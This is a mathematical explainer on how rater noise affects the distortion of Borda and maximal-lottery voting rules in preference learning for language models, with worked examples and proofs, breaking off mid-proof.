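# How Rater Noise Affects the Distortion of Borda and Maximal Lotteries in Preference Learning

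## Noisy raters, voting rules and the distortion ratio

Preference learning uses people's choices to decide what a system should produce. A rater compares two alternatives, such as two language model answers to the same question, and marks the better one. A voting rule takes many marks from many raters and returns one alternative (or one probability distribution over alternatives) for everybody. Raters disagree about what is good. They also choose with some randomness, so a rater sometimes marks the worse answer. Each mark records only which alternative the rater chose, not how much the rater cared.

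Distortion measures how much average utility a voting rule can lose because of this missing information. It is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility the raters could have had to the average utility the rule's output gives them. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best possible average utility, while a distortion of 2 means it achieves only half of that for some population of raters.

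The main result about noise is that, given unlimited comparisons, distortion rises rather than falls as raters become less noisy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) described raters' reliability by a number β, which is large when choices follow utility closely. For large β, they found a distortion of about β/2 for maximal lotteries and at least about β for the older Borda rule. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state that the distortion of maximal lotteries approaches 1 as β falls towards zero.

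Noise in raters' choices carries information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. A rater with a slight preference chooses almost at random, while a rater with a strong preference nearly always picks the same answer, and with enough comparisons this difference shows up in the totals. Without noise, two raters who prefer the same answer would make identical choices, however strongly each preferred it. Noise does make the data worse in one respect, because noisier raters must make more comparisons before any pattern shows.

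### How a noisy rater chooses

Suppose there are m alternatives, and each rater has a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for each alternative x. The average utility of x is the mean of u(x) over the population of raters. The average utility of a lottery, which is a probability distribution over alternatives, is the mean over both the raters and the lottery's random draw. Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so one rater may give 1 to every alternative while another gives 0.02 to a single alternative and 0 to the rest.

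A rater who compares x with y prefers x with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the individual Bradley–Terry model, which applies the formula Bradley and Terry published in 1952 to each rater's own utilities. With β = 5, a rater picks the better alternative 88 per cent of the time when it is better by 0.4, and 99.3 per cent of the time when it is better by 1, the largest possible difference. If the two alternatives are equally good, the rater is equally likely to pick either, whatever the value of β.

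We can also describe this behaviour, and extend it from pairs to full rankings, by supposing that the rater adds an independent random error to each utility and ranks the alternatives by the totals. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, common in the statistics of extreme values) with scale 1/β, the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly (Alipour and Goyal, 2026, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*). The chance that x comes first is then e^(βu(x)) divided by the sum of e^(βu(y)) over all alternatives y. The same formula, applied to the remaining alternatives, gives the chance of each coming second, and so on down the list. For any one pair, the Plackett–Luce model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution.

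The noise scale is 1/β, in the same units as utility. Each Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, which is roughly a quarter of the utility range at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues call β a "temperature", while Alipour and Goyal call it an inverse temperature. "Inverse temperature" is less likely to mislead, because randomness normally increases with temperature but decreases as β rises.

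The data come from n raters drawn independently from the population, each of whom makes one or more comparisons. The two alternatives in each comparison are drawn independently from a sampling distribution μ, which gives every alternative a positive probability. The win rate p(x beats y) is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers x to y. As n grows, the observed frequencies converge to these win rates.

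### Noise and disagreement

A win rate does not separate raters' errors from real differences between raters. Suppose β = 5 and x wins 60 per cent of comparisons with y. All raters might agree that x is better by 0.08, in which case every vote for y is an error. Alternatively, 68 per cent of raters might give x a utility of 0.4 and y a utility of 0, while the other 32 per cent give y a utility of 1 and x a utility of 0. In that case y has the higher average utility, 0.32 against 0.272, and most of the votes for y come from raters who prefer y.

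Much of the older statistical work on voting assumes pure error, where alternatives have one true quality, voters observe it imperfectly, and the voting rule is used to estimate it. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) carried out the first distortion analysis with noisy voters in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. They distinguish their model from pure error because, although their voters also choose randomly, each voter has separate costs for the candidates, given in their "metric" setting by each candidate's distance from the voter. With pure error, unlimited data solves the problem. If one rater, or many identical raters, compared every pair many times, standard estimation would recover the utilities up to a constant shift and identify the best alternative. Gölz and colleagues point out that this approach fails when the raters differ, are unlabeled and may each supply only one comparison.

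The 68/32 population also shows why less noise can mean a worse outcome. Keep the utilities fixed and change only β:

| β | Share of comparisons that x wins against y |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 49.3% |
| 2 | 50.7% |
| 5 | 60.1% |
| no noise | 68% |

At β = 1 the majority favours y, which is better on average. By β = 2 it favours x, and the majority for x grows as raters become more reliable. This happens because σ(t) is nearly a straight line for small t, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, but flattens for large t. For small β, the win rate of x is therefore close to 1/2 + (β/4)(average utility of x − average utility of y), so the majority favours the alternative with the higher average utility, which is the one a rule should choose. For large β, strength of feeling has much less effect on the win rate. The supporters of y care two and a half times as much as the supporters of x, but at β = 5 they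 choose their favourite 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the supporters of x.

The table also shows that noise makes a majority harder to detect. At β = 1, the correct majority is so thin that it takes about 21,000 comparisons to put it two standard errors away from a tie, whereas at β = 5 about a hundred are enough to establish the wrong majority. Goyal and Sarmasarkar note both that the chance of a voter reversing a pair depends on the strength of the preference and that too much randomness destroys useful information.

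### Borda and maximal lotteries on one table

With more than two alternatives, the rule has to combine several win rates, and rules differ in how they do it. In the table below for three alternatives, each row gives one alternative's win rates against the other two.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 70% | 40% |
| b | 30% | – | 60% |
| c | 60% | 40% | – |

The majorities form a cycle: a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The cycle must come from differences in the raters' utilities, because individual error cannot produce one. If all raters had the same utilities, the better alternative in each pair would win more than half the time, so the majorities would rank the three alternatives consistently.

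The Borda rule picks the alternative that wins the largest share of its comparisons. With unlimited data, Gölz and colleagues write the score of x as the sum over all alternatives y of μ(y) · p(x beats y), counting x as beating itself half the time. If a, b and c appear equally often, Borda picks a, which scores (50 + 70 + 40)/3 = 53.3 per cent, while b scores 46.7 per cent and c scores 50 per cent.

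That answer depends on μ. Suppose the raters' preferences stay the same but c appears three times as often as each of the others, so that μ is 0.2 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.6 for c. Most comparisons are then against c, which b beats but a does not. The scores become 48 per cent for a, 52 per cent for b and 50 per cent for c, so Borda picks b.

A maximal lottery is a distribution over alternatives that no other distribution beats on expected win rate. It is found by converting each win rate into a margin (wins minus losses) and treating the table of margins as a game in which two players each name an alternative and the winner collects the margin. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and a maximal lottery is a strategy that never loses on average. In the example, the margins are 0.4 for a over b, 0.2 for b over c and 0.2 for c over a. As in rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes, each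 alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 1/4 to a, 1/4 to b and 1/2 to c. Against a, this lottery wins 1/4 × 50 + 1/4 × 30 + 1/2 × 60 = 50 per cent of the time, and it also wins 50 per cent of the time against b or c. The lottery does not depend on the sampling distribution μ, as long as every pair is sampled often enough to estimate its win rate reliably.

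A Condorcet loser is an alternative that loses to every other alternative by majority. The table has none, since each alternative wins one contest. Both rules avoid a Condorcet loser. Its Borda score is below 50 per cent, and the μ-weighted mean score is exactly 50 per cent, so another alternative must score higher. In the game, a player who names the Condorcet loser loses on average to any strategy that names another alternative with any positive probability, so a maximal lottery gives it no weight.

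It is worth seeing what the two rules deliver to actual raters. One population that produces the table, to the nearest per cent, has β = 5.8 and three groups:

| Share of raters | u(a) | u(b) | u(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 26% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 37% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The average utilities are 0.555 for a, 0.445 for b and 0.5 for c. With equal sampling, Borda picks a, the best of the three, while the maximal lottery gives an average utility of 0.5, which is lower than a's by a factor of 1.11. With the lopsided μ, Borda picks b, the worst of the three, whose average utility is lower than a's by a factor of 1.25.

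### From one population to the worst one

Ratios for a single population say little about a rule in general, because nobody who runs the rule knows the utilities. A guarantee has to hold for all populations that the raters might have come from. Gölz and colleagues therefore define the distortion of a rule f in two steps. They fix a population D and let the number of raters n go to infinity, which gives

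distortion of f on D = limsup (n → ∞) of [ max over x of the average utility of x ] / [ expected average utility of f's output after n raters ].

They then take the largest value of this ratio over all populations D. (The "limsup" is the largest value that the ratio keeps returning to, in case it never settles.)

Because n goes to infinity first, distortion excludes sampling error and measures only the loss that would remain even if the win rates were known exactly. This also makes the result for small β less surprising. No amount of data helps when β is exactly 0, because every choice is then a fair coin flip. But any positive β, however small, tilts the win rates very slightly towards the alternative with the higher average utility, and an unlimited sample can detect the tilt.

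On the three-group population above, Borda with equal sampling did better than the maximal lottery, but maximal lotteries do better in the worst case. At β = 5.8, their distortion is at most about 2.9, and Gölz and colleagues show that Borda's worst-case distortion is strictly larger.

### Why rankings without noise do so badly

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for voters who rank alternatives in the exact order of their utilities. Even these accurate rankings don't show how strongly a voter prefers one alternative to another. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of the loss this can cause. Half the voters rank a above b and half rank b above a, so the rule has no basis for choosing between them. Suppose it picks a. The voters who prefer a may be almost indifferent, with a utility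 of about 1/2 for each alternative, while the others have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. The average utility is then about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, three times as much.

The losses grow with the number of alternatives, and without some limit on utilities they grow for a trivial reason. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues consider an election with m alternatives, each of which is some voter's favourite. Any rule, randomised or not, gives some alternative a probability of at most 1/m, and a single voter who ranks that alternative first may have an enormous utility for it while all other utilities are close to zero. To rule this out, they assume that each voter's utilities sum to 1, as is standard in most of the classical literature.

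Borda's distortion has no finite bound even then. Suppose there are four alternatives, and half the voters rank them a, b, d, c while the other half rank them c, b, d, a. The classical Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points by position, so b averages 2 points, a and c average 1.5, and d averages 1. Borda elects b, which everyone ranks second. If each voter's utility is almost all on their favourite, with a small amount ε on b, then the average utility of a is close to 1/2 and that of b is ε, so their ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

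Plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places, does better by this measure. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) show in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* that its ratio is at most m². The winner has at least n/m of the n first places, and each of those voters has a utility of at least 1/m for their favourite, because m utilities that sum to 1 cannot all be smaller. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², and no alternative can have a total above n.

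No deterministic rule improves on that order of magnitude, as shown by an election sketched in the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues. Two of the m alternatives, r and s, never come first, and each is the second choice of half the n voters. The other m − 2 alternatives split the first places equally. The rankings don't distinguish these front-runners from one another, or r from s, so a deterministic rule that picks a front-runner might pick p, and one that picks a runner-up might pick r. Only p's few supporters get any utility from p or r, and they value every alternative at 1/m, so either winner has a total utility of n/(m(m − 2)). Every voter who ranks s second splits their utility evenly between their favourite and s, which gives s a total of n/4.

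Randomisation can reduce the worst-case distortion, but only to order √m. Boutilier and colleagues divide the voters into √m equal groups, each with its own favourite alternative. Under any rule, at least one of these favourites, k, wins with probability at most 1/√m. Suppose the voters in its group give k a utility of 1, and everyone else gives 1/m to every alternative. The average utility of k is then between 1/√m and 2/√m, and no other alternative averages more than 1/m. The rule's expected average utility is therefore at most (1/√m)(2/√m) + 1/m = 3/m, and the distortion is at least √m/3. With 900 alternatives, no rule can guarantee more than a tenth of the best average utility. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) attributes the matching upper bound of order √m to a method called the Stable Lottery Rule. A language model has a practically uncountable number of possible answers to a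 question, so a guarantee that weakens with √m is of little use there.

In these results, plurality was the best deterministic rule and Borda was one of the worst, even though plurality uses only the top choice in each ranking and minor candidates can easily split its vote. Alipour and Goyal remark that such findings have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems.

Noise changes the result of the four-alternative election. Suppose the same voters make Bradley–Terry choices with β = 5, and ε is very small. They still choose their favourite almost every time, but they choose almost at random between b and the alternatives they consider worthless. Half of the voters prefer a to b with near certainty and the other half choose between them almost at random, so a beats b in about 75 per cent of comparisons. Across its three opponents, a wins about two thirds of the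 time and b about one third, so Borda elects a or its equal c. Every voter ranks b second but values it barely more than their last choice, which shows up in the noisy comparisons but not in the rankings. The bounds of Gölz and colleagues for Borda and maximal lotteries do not depend on m, and they hold without the assumption that utilities sum to 1.

Caragiannis and Procaccia had already found a case in which randomness removes almost all of the loss. In their voting scheme for cooperating software agents, each agent votes for a single alternative with probability equal to its utility for that alternative. The expected number of votes for x then equals the total utility of x, and with at least m² agents, the distortion approaches 1 as the election grows. This works because the probability of a vote is linear in utility. Under the Bradley–Terry model, human raters' choice probabilities instead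 follow the S-shaped curve σ, which is close to linear only when β is small.

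## The loss no rule avoids, and how maximal lotteries attain it

The voting scheme of Caragiannis and Procaccia loses almost nothing because the probability of a vote is linear in utility. Pairwise comparisons would work just as well if they were linear. Write A(x) for the average utility of x, and suppose that each rater preferred x to y with probability 1/2 + c(u(x) − u(y)), where c is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1/2. The mean of this expression over all raters is

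p(x beats y) = 1/2 + c(A(x) − A(y)).

The win rate would then depend only on the two average utilities, no matter how much the raters disagreed. The alternative with the higher average would always win a majority, and subtracting one half from its win rate and dividing by c would give the exact difference between the two averages.

Borda and maximal lotteries would both have a distortion of 1 in this case. The Borda score of x would be 1/2 + c(A(x) − A(μ)), where A(μ) is the average utility of an alternative drawn from the sampling distribution μ. The best alternative would therefore have the highest score for any μ. It would also beat every other alternative by majority, so a maximal lottery would give it all the probability.

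### What the curve does to a win rate

Bradley–Terry choices are not linear, because σ flattens for large differences in utility. With β = 5, the effect on a single rater is as follows:

| Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the better alternative | Lead over 1/2, per unit of utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.2% | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 77.7% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 0.85 |
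| 1 | 99.3% | 0.49 |

In the linear model the last column would be constant. Here a unit of utility moves the win rate by 1.25 if it is spread over many raters with tiny preferences, but by only 0.49 if it belongs to a rater with the strongest possible preference. The ratio of these numbers, 2.53, is also the distortion that remains at β = 5 after unlimited comparisons, as the rest of this section proves.

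### The linearisation lemma

Gölz and colleagues handle the curve by trapping it between straight lines. They use two slopes. L is the slope of σ at zero, where the curve is steepest, and it equals 1/4. The other slope belongs to the straight line (or chord) that joins the point on the curve at 0 to the point at β:

ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

With β = 5, ℓ is 0.0987. The chord is always less steep than the tangent, so ℓ is smaller than L.

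The lemma states that, for any population of raters and any two alternatives x and y,

β(ℓA(x) − LA(y)) ≤ p(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β(LA(x) − ℓA(y)).

To prove the upper bound, let u and v be a single rater's utilities for x and y.

Suppose that u is at least as large as v. As Alipour and Goyal note, σ is concave to the right of zero, which means that it bends downwards and stays below its tangent at zero. Therefore

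σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ βL(u − v) ≤ β(Lu − ℓv).

The last step replaces the L in front of v with the smaller number ℓ. Because v is not negative, this subtracts less and can only raise the right-hand side.

Now suppose that u is smaller than v. To the left of zero, σ is convex, so it stays below the chord that joins its values at −β and 0. By symmetry this chord also has slope ℓ. Therefore

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ βℓ(u − v) ≤ β(Lu − ℓv).

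This time the last step replaces the ℓ in front of u with the larger number L, which again cannot lower the right-hand side because u is not negative.

The same inequality therefore holds for every rater, and its right-hand side is linear in the rater's utilities. Averaging over all raters replaces u with A(x) and v with A(y), which gives the upper bound. The lower bound follows from exchanging x and y, because the two win rates add up to 1.

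The proof needs utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Replacing L and ℓ requires nonnegative utilities, and the chord covers the whole curve only if no difference exceeds 1.

For a given pair, the limits on the win rate can be wide. In the earlier population, where 68 per cent of raters mildly prefer x and 32 per cent strongly prefer y, the average utilities are 0.272 for x and 0.32 for y. With β = 5, x's win rate could be anywhere from 23.4 to 68.2 per cent under the lemma, and it is actually 60.1 per cent.

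The lemma is more useful in the other direction, when the win rate is known and the utilities are not. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the upper bound cannot be negative, so LA(x) ≥ ℓA(y). In other words, the average utility of y is at most L/ℓ times the average utility of x. This ratio is the constant D*(β):

D*(β) = L/ℓ = (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The last step uses σ(β) − 1/2 = (1 − e^(−β))/(2(1 + e^(−β))). Rewriting D*(β) as β/2 + β/(e^β − 1) shows how quickly it approaches β/2. The second term is 0.034 at β = 5 and less than 0.0005 at β = 10.

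A majority win therefore limits how far the winner's average utility can fall below the loser's, even when nobody knows the utilities. With β = 5, an alternative that beats or ties with another has at least 1/2.53, or 39 per cent, of the other's average utility, so one that beats all the others has at least 39 per cent of the best average utility available. To judge the size of the constant, Gölz and colleagues consider a rater who would choose the worst possible alternative over the best possible one in 1 per cent of comparisons. In that case β is about 4.6 and D*(β) is about 2.34, which they consider quite a reasonable guarantee for the worst case.

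### A population in which everything ties

No argument can give a smaller constant, because some populations leave almost no slack in the lemma's upper bound. A rater who assigns utility 0 to y and a very small utility to x leaves almost no slack, because the tangent hardly differs from the curve near zero. A rater who assigns utility 0 to x and 1 to y leaves none, because the chord meets the curve at that end. If a population consists of these two kinds of rater and x and y tie, then A(y) must be almost exactly D*(β) times A(x).

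Gölz and colleagues build such a population with any number m of alternatives. A small minority of raters, a share θ of the population, give a utility of 1 to one alternative, a, and 0 to every other alternative, b. The majority give 0 to a and a small utility ε to each b.

Two of the ordinary alternatives always tie, since every rater values them equally. Between a and b, a minority rater's chance of choosing a is above one half by σ(β) − 1/2, and a majority rater's chance is below one half by σ(βε) − 1/2. The two groups cancel out if

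θ(σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − θ)(σ(βε) − 1/2).

Brodkey and colleagues solve this for the minority's share, which gives

θ = (σ(βε) − 1/2)/(σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1).

Take β = 5 and ε = 0.01. The minority is then 2.47 per cent of the population, and 100,000 comparisons between a and b, each by a different rater, would on average come out like this:

| | Raters | Votes for a | Votes for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2,471 | 2,454 | 17 |
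| Majority | 97,529 | 47,546 | 49,983 |
| Total | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Nearly all the votes for a come from raters who slightly prefer b and chose a by mistake. Overall, raters with this slight preference cast only slightly more votes for b than for a, but that surplus is enough to cancel the minority's votes.

The average utility of a is 0.0247, because 2.47 per cent of raters give it a utility of 1. The average utility of b is 0.0098, because 97.53 per cent of raters give it 0.01. The average utility of a is thus 2.53 times that of b, yet every pair of alternatives ties.

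For other values of ε, the balance condition gives the ratio of the two averages as

A(a)/A(b) = (σ(βε) − 1/2)/(ε(σ(β) − 1/2)).

As ε approaches zero, (σ(βε) − 1/2)/ε approaches β/4 and the ratio approaches D*(β). No population in this sequence reaches D*(β) exactly, because σ is strictly concave to the right of zero and so stays strictly below its tangent at zero.

The size of ε also matters for how we should interpret the loss. At β = 5:

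| ε | Minority | A(a) | A(b) | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 2.53 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 2.48 | 0.119 |
| 0.35 | 41.6% | 0.416 | 0.204 | 2.04 | 0.212 |

The worst ratio, in the top row, comes from a population that gets almost nothing from any alternative. Choosing b instead of a lowers average utility there by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, which might not matter to someone concerned with absolute loss. The result also holds in less extreme cases. In the bottom row, the minority makes up 42 per cent of the raters, every pair still ties, and b still delivers less than half the average utility of a.

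### One comparison per rater

The argument so far shows only that a tie can hide a large difference. To derive a limit on all voting rules, Gölz and colleagues consider data in which each rater makes a single comparison. Each comparison is between two tied alternatives, and each rater is drawn independently from the population. The results therefore follow the same distribution as a series of fair coin flips, whichever alternative is the special one.

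There are m versions of this population, one for each alternative that might be special. Since all of them produce data with the same distribution, a rule's output also has the same distribution in all of them. The rule's probabilities add up to 1, so at least one alternative receives a probability of at most 1/m. In the version where that alternative is the special one, the average utility that the rule delivers is at most

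(1/m)A(a) + (1 − 1/m)A(b).

With many alternatives the first term becomes negligible, and the rule delivers little more than A(b). Letting m grow and ε shrink brings the distortion as close to D*(β) as we like. (Distortion takes a limit over the number of raters, and a rule might favour different alternatives at different sample sizes. But there are only m alternatives, so at least one of them must receive a probability of at most 1/m at infinitely many sample sizes.)

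The argument's lower bound on the ratio rises with the number of alternatives. At β = 5, the bound is only 1.43 with two alternatives, because a rule that picks at random has an even chance of picking the better one. It rises to 2.20 with ten alternatives and 2.50 with a hundred. A language model can produce far more than a hundred answers to most questions.

A rule cannot avoid this loss by using the value of β. Even a full description of the two groups and their sizes, lacking only the identity of the special alternative, would not help, because every comparison would still be a fair coin flip. Brodkey and colleagues show that, for the same reason, the bound holds at every sample size and for a rule that chooses each pair based on earlier results.

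This loss comes from disagreement among raters, not from ignorance about how they choose. Gölz and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Wang, Liu and Jin, who showed that comparisons may fail to determine the best policy when the formula linking utilities to choices is unknown. The formula is known exactly for the population above. Statisticians had also established that comparisons often cannot reveal the make-up of a mixed population. Gölz and colleagues add a measure of how much average utility can be lost as a result.

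### Several comparisons per rater

The coin-flip argument can fail if the data show which comparisons came from the same rater. Suppose one rater compares a with two of the ordinary alternatives. Most minority raters choose a both times, so a wins both comparisons more often than it would if the results were separate coin flips. If a rater's errors in the two comparisons are independent, a wins both in 25.6 per cent of cases and loses both in 25.6 per cent (with β = 5 and ε = 0.01). For an ordinary alternative compared with two others, both figures are exactly 25 per cent. All the win rates are still 50 per cent, but with enough raters the correlation would distinguish a from the ordinary alternatives.

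That still does not show that a is the best alternative. In a mirror image of the population, the same 2.47 per cent of raters give a utility of 0 to a and 1 to everything else, while the other raters give 0.01 to a and 0 to everything else. This makes a the worst alternative, with an average utility of 0.0098 against 0.0247 for the others. But all the win rates are again 50 per cent, and a again wins both comparisons 25.6 per cent of the time and loses both 25.6 per cent of the time. With two comparisons per rater and independent errors, the data from the two populations have the same distribution, so a rule that chose a would do well in one population and badly in the other. No rule can keep the ratio below 1.43 in both.

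A third comparison distinguishes the original population from its mirror image. In the original, a wins all three comparisons in 13.7 per cent of cases and loses all three in 13.1 per cent, and in the mirror image these figures are swapped. Given enough raters, a rule designed to look for such patterns could therefore identify the best alternative in this example.

Gölz and colleagues make no assumption about how one rater's answers are related. The errors might be independent, or all the answers might come from a single Plackett–Luce ranking and so never contradict one another. For two or more comparisons per rater, they therefore limit their lower bound to rules that give a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, a condition Alipour and Goyal call the probabilistic Condorcet loser criterion. The criterion is weak, since even drawing an alternative uniformly at random satisfies it.

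The proof needs only a small change to the population. If the majority's utility for the ordinary alternatives rises from ε to slightly above it, a loses to each of them by a tiny margin. With enough data, a is almost certain to appear as a Condorcet loser, and a rule that satisfies the criterion gives it a probability of at most 1/m. The ratio of the average utilities hardly changes, so the distortion again approaches D*(β) as the number of alternatives grows and ε and the increase in utility shrink.

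The best alternative in this population is the Condorcet loser, so avoiding Condorcet losers, which is normally thought to be a virtue in a voting rule, causes the loss. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound also holds for rules that instead give a probability of at least 1 − 1/m to an alternative that beats all the others. In that version of the proof, they raise the majority's utility for one ordinary alternative, which then beats everything else by a tiny margin.

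A rule that satisfied neither requirement might do better by using the correlations. Gölz and colleagues call such a rule "arguably unnatural", since it would have to choose an alternative that loses every majority contest. Whether that is a good reason to exclude it depends on how much one trusts the model, because inferring a strong preference from the pattern of a rater's answers relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If the answers were correlated for some other reason, the same pattern could lead the rule to choose the wrong alternative.

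### Why maximal lotteries lose no more than this

An alternative that beats all the others has at least 1/D*(β) of the best average utility, as shown above. When majorities form a cycle, every alternative loses to at least one other. That other might be the best one, so the lemma applied to the pair no longer gives the guarantee. A maximal lottery avoids this problem because it is a mixture of alternatives that, as a whole, loses to nothing.

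The proof starts from the two-player game that defines the lottery, in which the payoffs are win-rate margins. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) calls this the Condorcet game and uses equivalent payoffs, where each player receives the win rate of their alternative over the other player's, or 1/2 if both name the same one.

The steps are as follows.

1. The game has a value, which is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can hold the first player to. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem.

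2. The value is zero. The players have the same options and the payoffs are symmetric, so if one player could guarantee a positive margin, the other could guarantee it too by playing the same way. They cannot both win on average, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

3. A maximal lottery π is a best strategy in this game, so its expected margin is at least zero against every opponent. That is the same as an expected win rate of at least one half.

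4. One possible opponent is the player who always names x*, the alternative with the highest average utility. Nobody running the rule knows which alternative this is, but the guarantee in step 3 covers all opponents and so it covers this one. Therefore the mean of p(x beats x*), when x is drawn from π, is at least 1/2.

5. For each x that the lottery might draw, the linearisation lemma gives p(x beats x*) − 1/2 ≤ β(LA(x) − ℓA(x*)). Taking the mean over the lottery's draw, and writing A(π) for the average utility of the lottery, we get

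   0 ≤ mean of p(x beats x*) − 1/2 ≤ β(LA(π) − ℓA(x*)).

6. Therefore LA(π) ≥ ℓA(x*), and so A(x*)/A(π) ≤ L/ℓ = D*(β).

The proof uses the lemma only once because it compares the lottery directly with the best alternative. It involves neither the number of alternatives nor the sampling distribution μ, and the guarantee holds for every maximal lottery.

In the earlier example with a cycle, the lottery wins exactly half the time against the best alternative, so step 4 holds with equality. But the actual ratio of 1.11 is far below the guarantee of 2.92. Most of the difference comes from step 5, because the lemma also covers raters who are nearly indifferent to everything or who care about a single alternative, and the three groups in this example are far from both extremes.

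Maximal lotteries thus have a distortion of at most D*(β), and the minority–majority population shows that this bound is tight even with two alternatives. If b beats a slightly, the lottery puts all its probability on b, and the ratio comes as close to D*(β) as we like. The distortion of maximal lotteries is therefore exactly D*(β), including the small term β/(e^β − 1) that disappears when we round the result to β/2. Upper and lower bounds rarely agree this closely. For example, the √m bounds for noiseless rankings agree only up to a constant factor.

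An approximate solution of the game is nearly as good as an exact one. Suppose that no opponent beats a lottery π by an expected margin of more than δ. Brodkey and colleagues run the same argument with −δ in place of zero and obtain

A(π) ≥ A(x*)/D*(β) − 2δ/β.

With β = 5, a lottery that loses to some opponent by 51 per cent to 49 has δ = 0.02, and its guarantee falls by only 0.008. This tolerance is useful in practice because an algorithm that learns from a finite number of comparisons will usually find only an approximate maximal lottery.

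Maximal lotteries are also optimal in the older metric setting, where distances take the place of utilities. According to *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, their distortion there is at most 3, and no rule that uses only the pairwise vote shares can guarantee less. The metric result assumes no noise but requires distances to obey the triangle inequality, while the result for noisy raters allows any utilities between 0 and 1 but relies on the noise to reveal how strong they are.

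Randomising seems to account for part of the advantage of maximal lotteries. Alipour and Goyal prove that, for large β, deterministic rules that use only the pairwise margins, rounded to some fixed precision, have a distortion of at least about 0.625β. This is a quarter more than the β/2 of maximal lotteries. Their proof does not cover deterministic rules that use the exact margins, such as Borda. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D*(β)² for Borda, instead of D*(β), because their proof applies the linearisation lemma twice.

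## Borda: why its loss can be up to twice as large

A maximal lottery never loses on average to the best alternative, and its distortion bound follows from that one comparison. The Borda winner can lose to the best alternative and still come first, because its score also counts its results against the other alternatives. We therefore have to bound its loss indirectly, by comparing how it and the best alternative do against those others.

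With two alternatives, Borda picks the majority winner, and its distortion is D*(β), the same as that of maximal lotteries. With three or more, Borda's worst-case distortion is higher than D*(β) for every β, and almost twice as high when β is large.

### The squared bound

Suppose the data are unlimited. Let w be the alternative that Borda picks, x* the one with the highest average utility, and B(x) the Borda score of x. Gölz and colleagues start from the facts that B(w) ≥ B(x*) and B(w) ≥ 1/2. The second holds because the μ-weighted mean of all the scores is exactly 1/2.

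They first apply the linearisation lemma, which traps every win rate between two linear functions of average utility, to w and each of its opponents. Averaging over the opponents gives

B(w) − 1/2 ≤ β(LA(w) − ℓA(μ)),

where L and ℓ are the slopes of the tangent and the chord, and A(μ) is the average utility of an opponent drawn from μ. They then apply the lemma a second time, to x* and the same opponents:

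B(x*) − 1/2 ≥ β(ℓA(x*) − LA(μ)).

Since B(w) is at least B(x*), the right-hand side of the first inequality is at least as large as that of the second. Rearranging, and writing D* for L/ℓ, we get

A(x*) ≤ D*A(w) + (D* − 1)A(μ).

The last term would vanish if σ were a straight line, but because σ is curved, the proof needs a limit on A(μ). The first inequality supplies one. Because B(w) is at least one half, A(μ) can be at most D*A(w). Substituting this gives

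A(x*) ≤ D*A(w) + (D* − 1)D*A(w) = (D*)²A(w).

At β = 5, the bound is 2.53 + 1.53 × 2.53 = 6.42.

For large β this is too pessimistic, because the two uses of the lemma are tight under conflicting assumptions about the same raters. The limit on B(w) is tight only if the opponents' average utility comes from raters who value them at 1, whereas the limit on B(x*) is tight only if that average comes from raters who value them at almost 0.

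### The doubled bound

Alipour and Goyal avoid this conflict by measuring both scores from the same starting point. An alternative worth 0 to every rater has a win rate z(y) against y, equal to the mean of σ(−βu(y)) over the raters. Their proof relies on three inequalities.

1. p(w beats y) ≤ z(y) + βLA(w). The slope of σ is never more than L, so raising an alternative's utility from 0 to u(w) raises a rater's chance of choosing it by at most βLu(w).

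2. p(x* beats y) ≥ z(y) + βℓ(A(x*) − A(y)). A rater who values x* at least as highly as y chooses it with a probability of at least 1/2 + βℓ(u(x*) − u(y)), because the curve lies above its chord, and would choose the worthless alternative at most half the time. Any other rater is still at least as likely to choose x* as the worthless alternative, while u(x*) − u(y) is negative.

3. z(y) ≤ 1/2 − βℓA(y). This follows from the same chord, since a worthless alternative loses to y whenever y does not lose to it.

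The rest of the proof goes case by case. If w beats or ties with x*, applying the lemma to that pair gives a ratio of at most D*.

If x* beats w, the contests between the two of them can only have helped x* and hurt w. We can therefore leave them out, and w must still do at least as well as x* against the remaining alternatives and win at least half of those comparisons. Let A(o) be the average utility of the remaining alternatives, weighted by how often μ supplies each one. When we put inequalities 1 and 2 into the first of these conditions, the z terms cancel, which leaves

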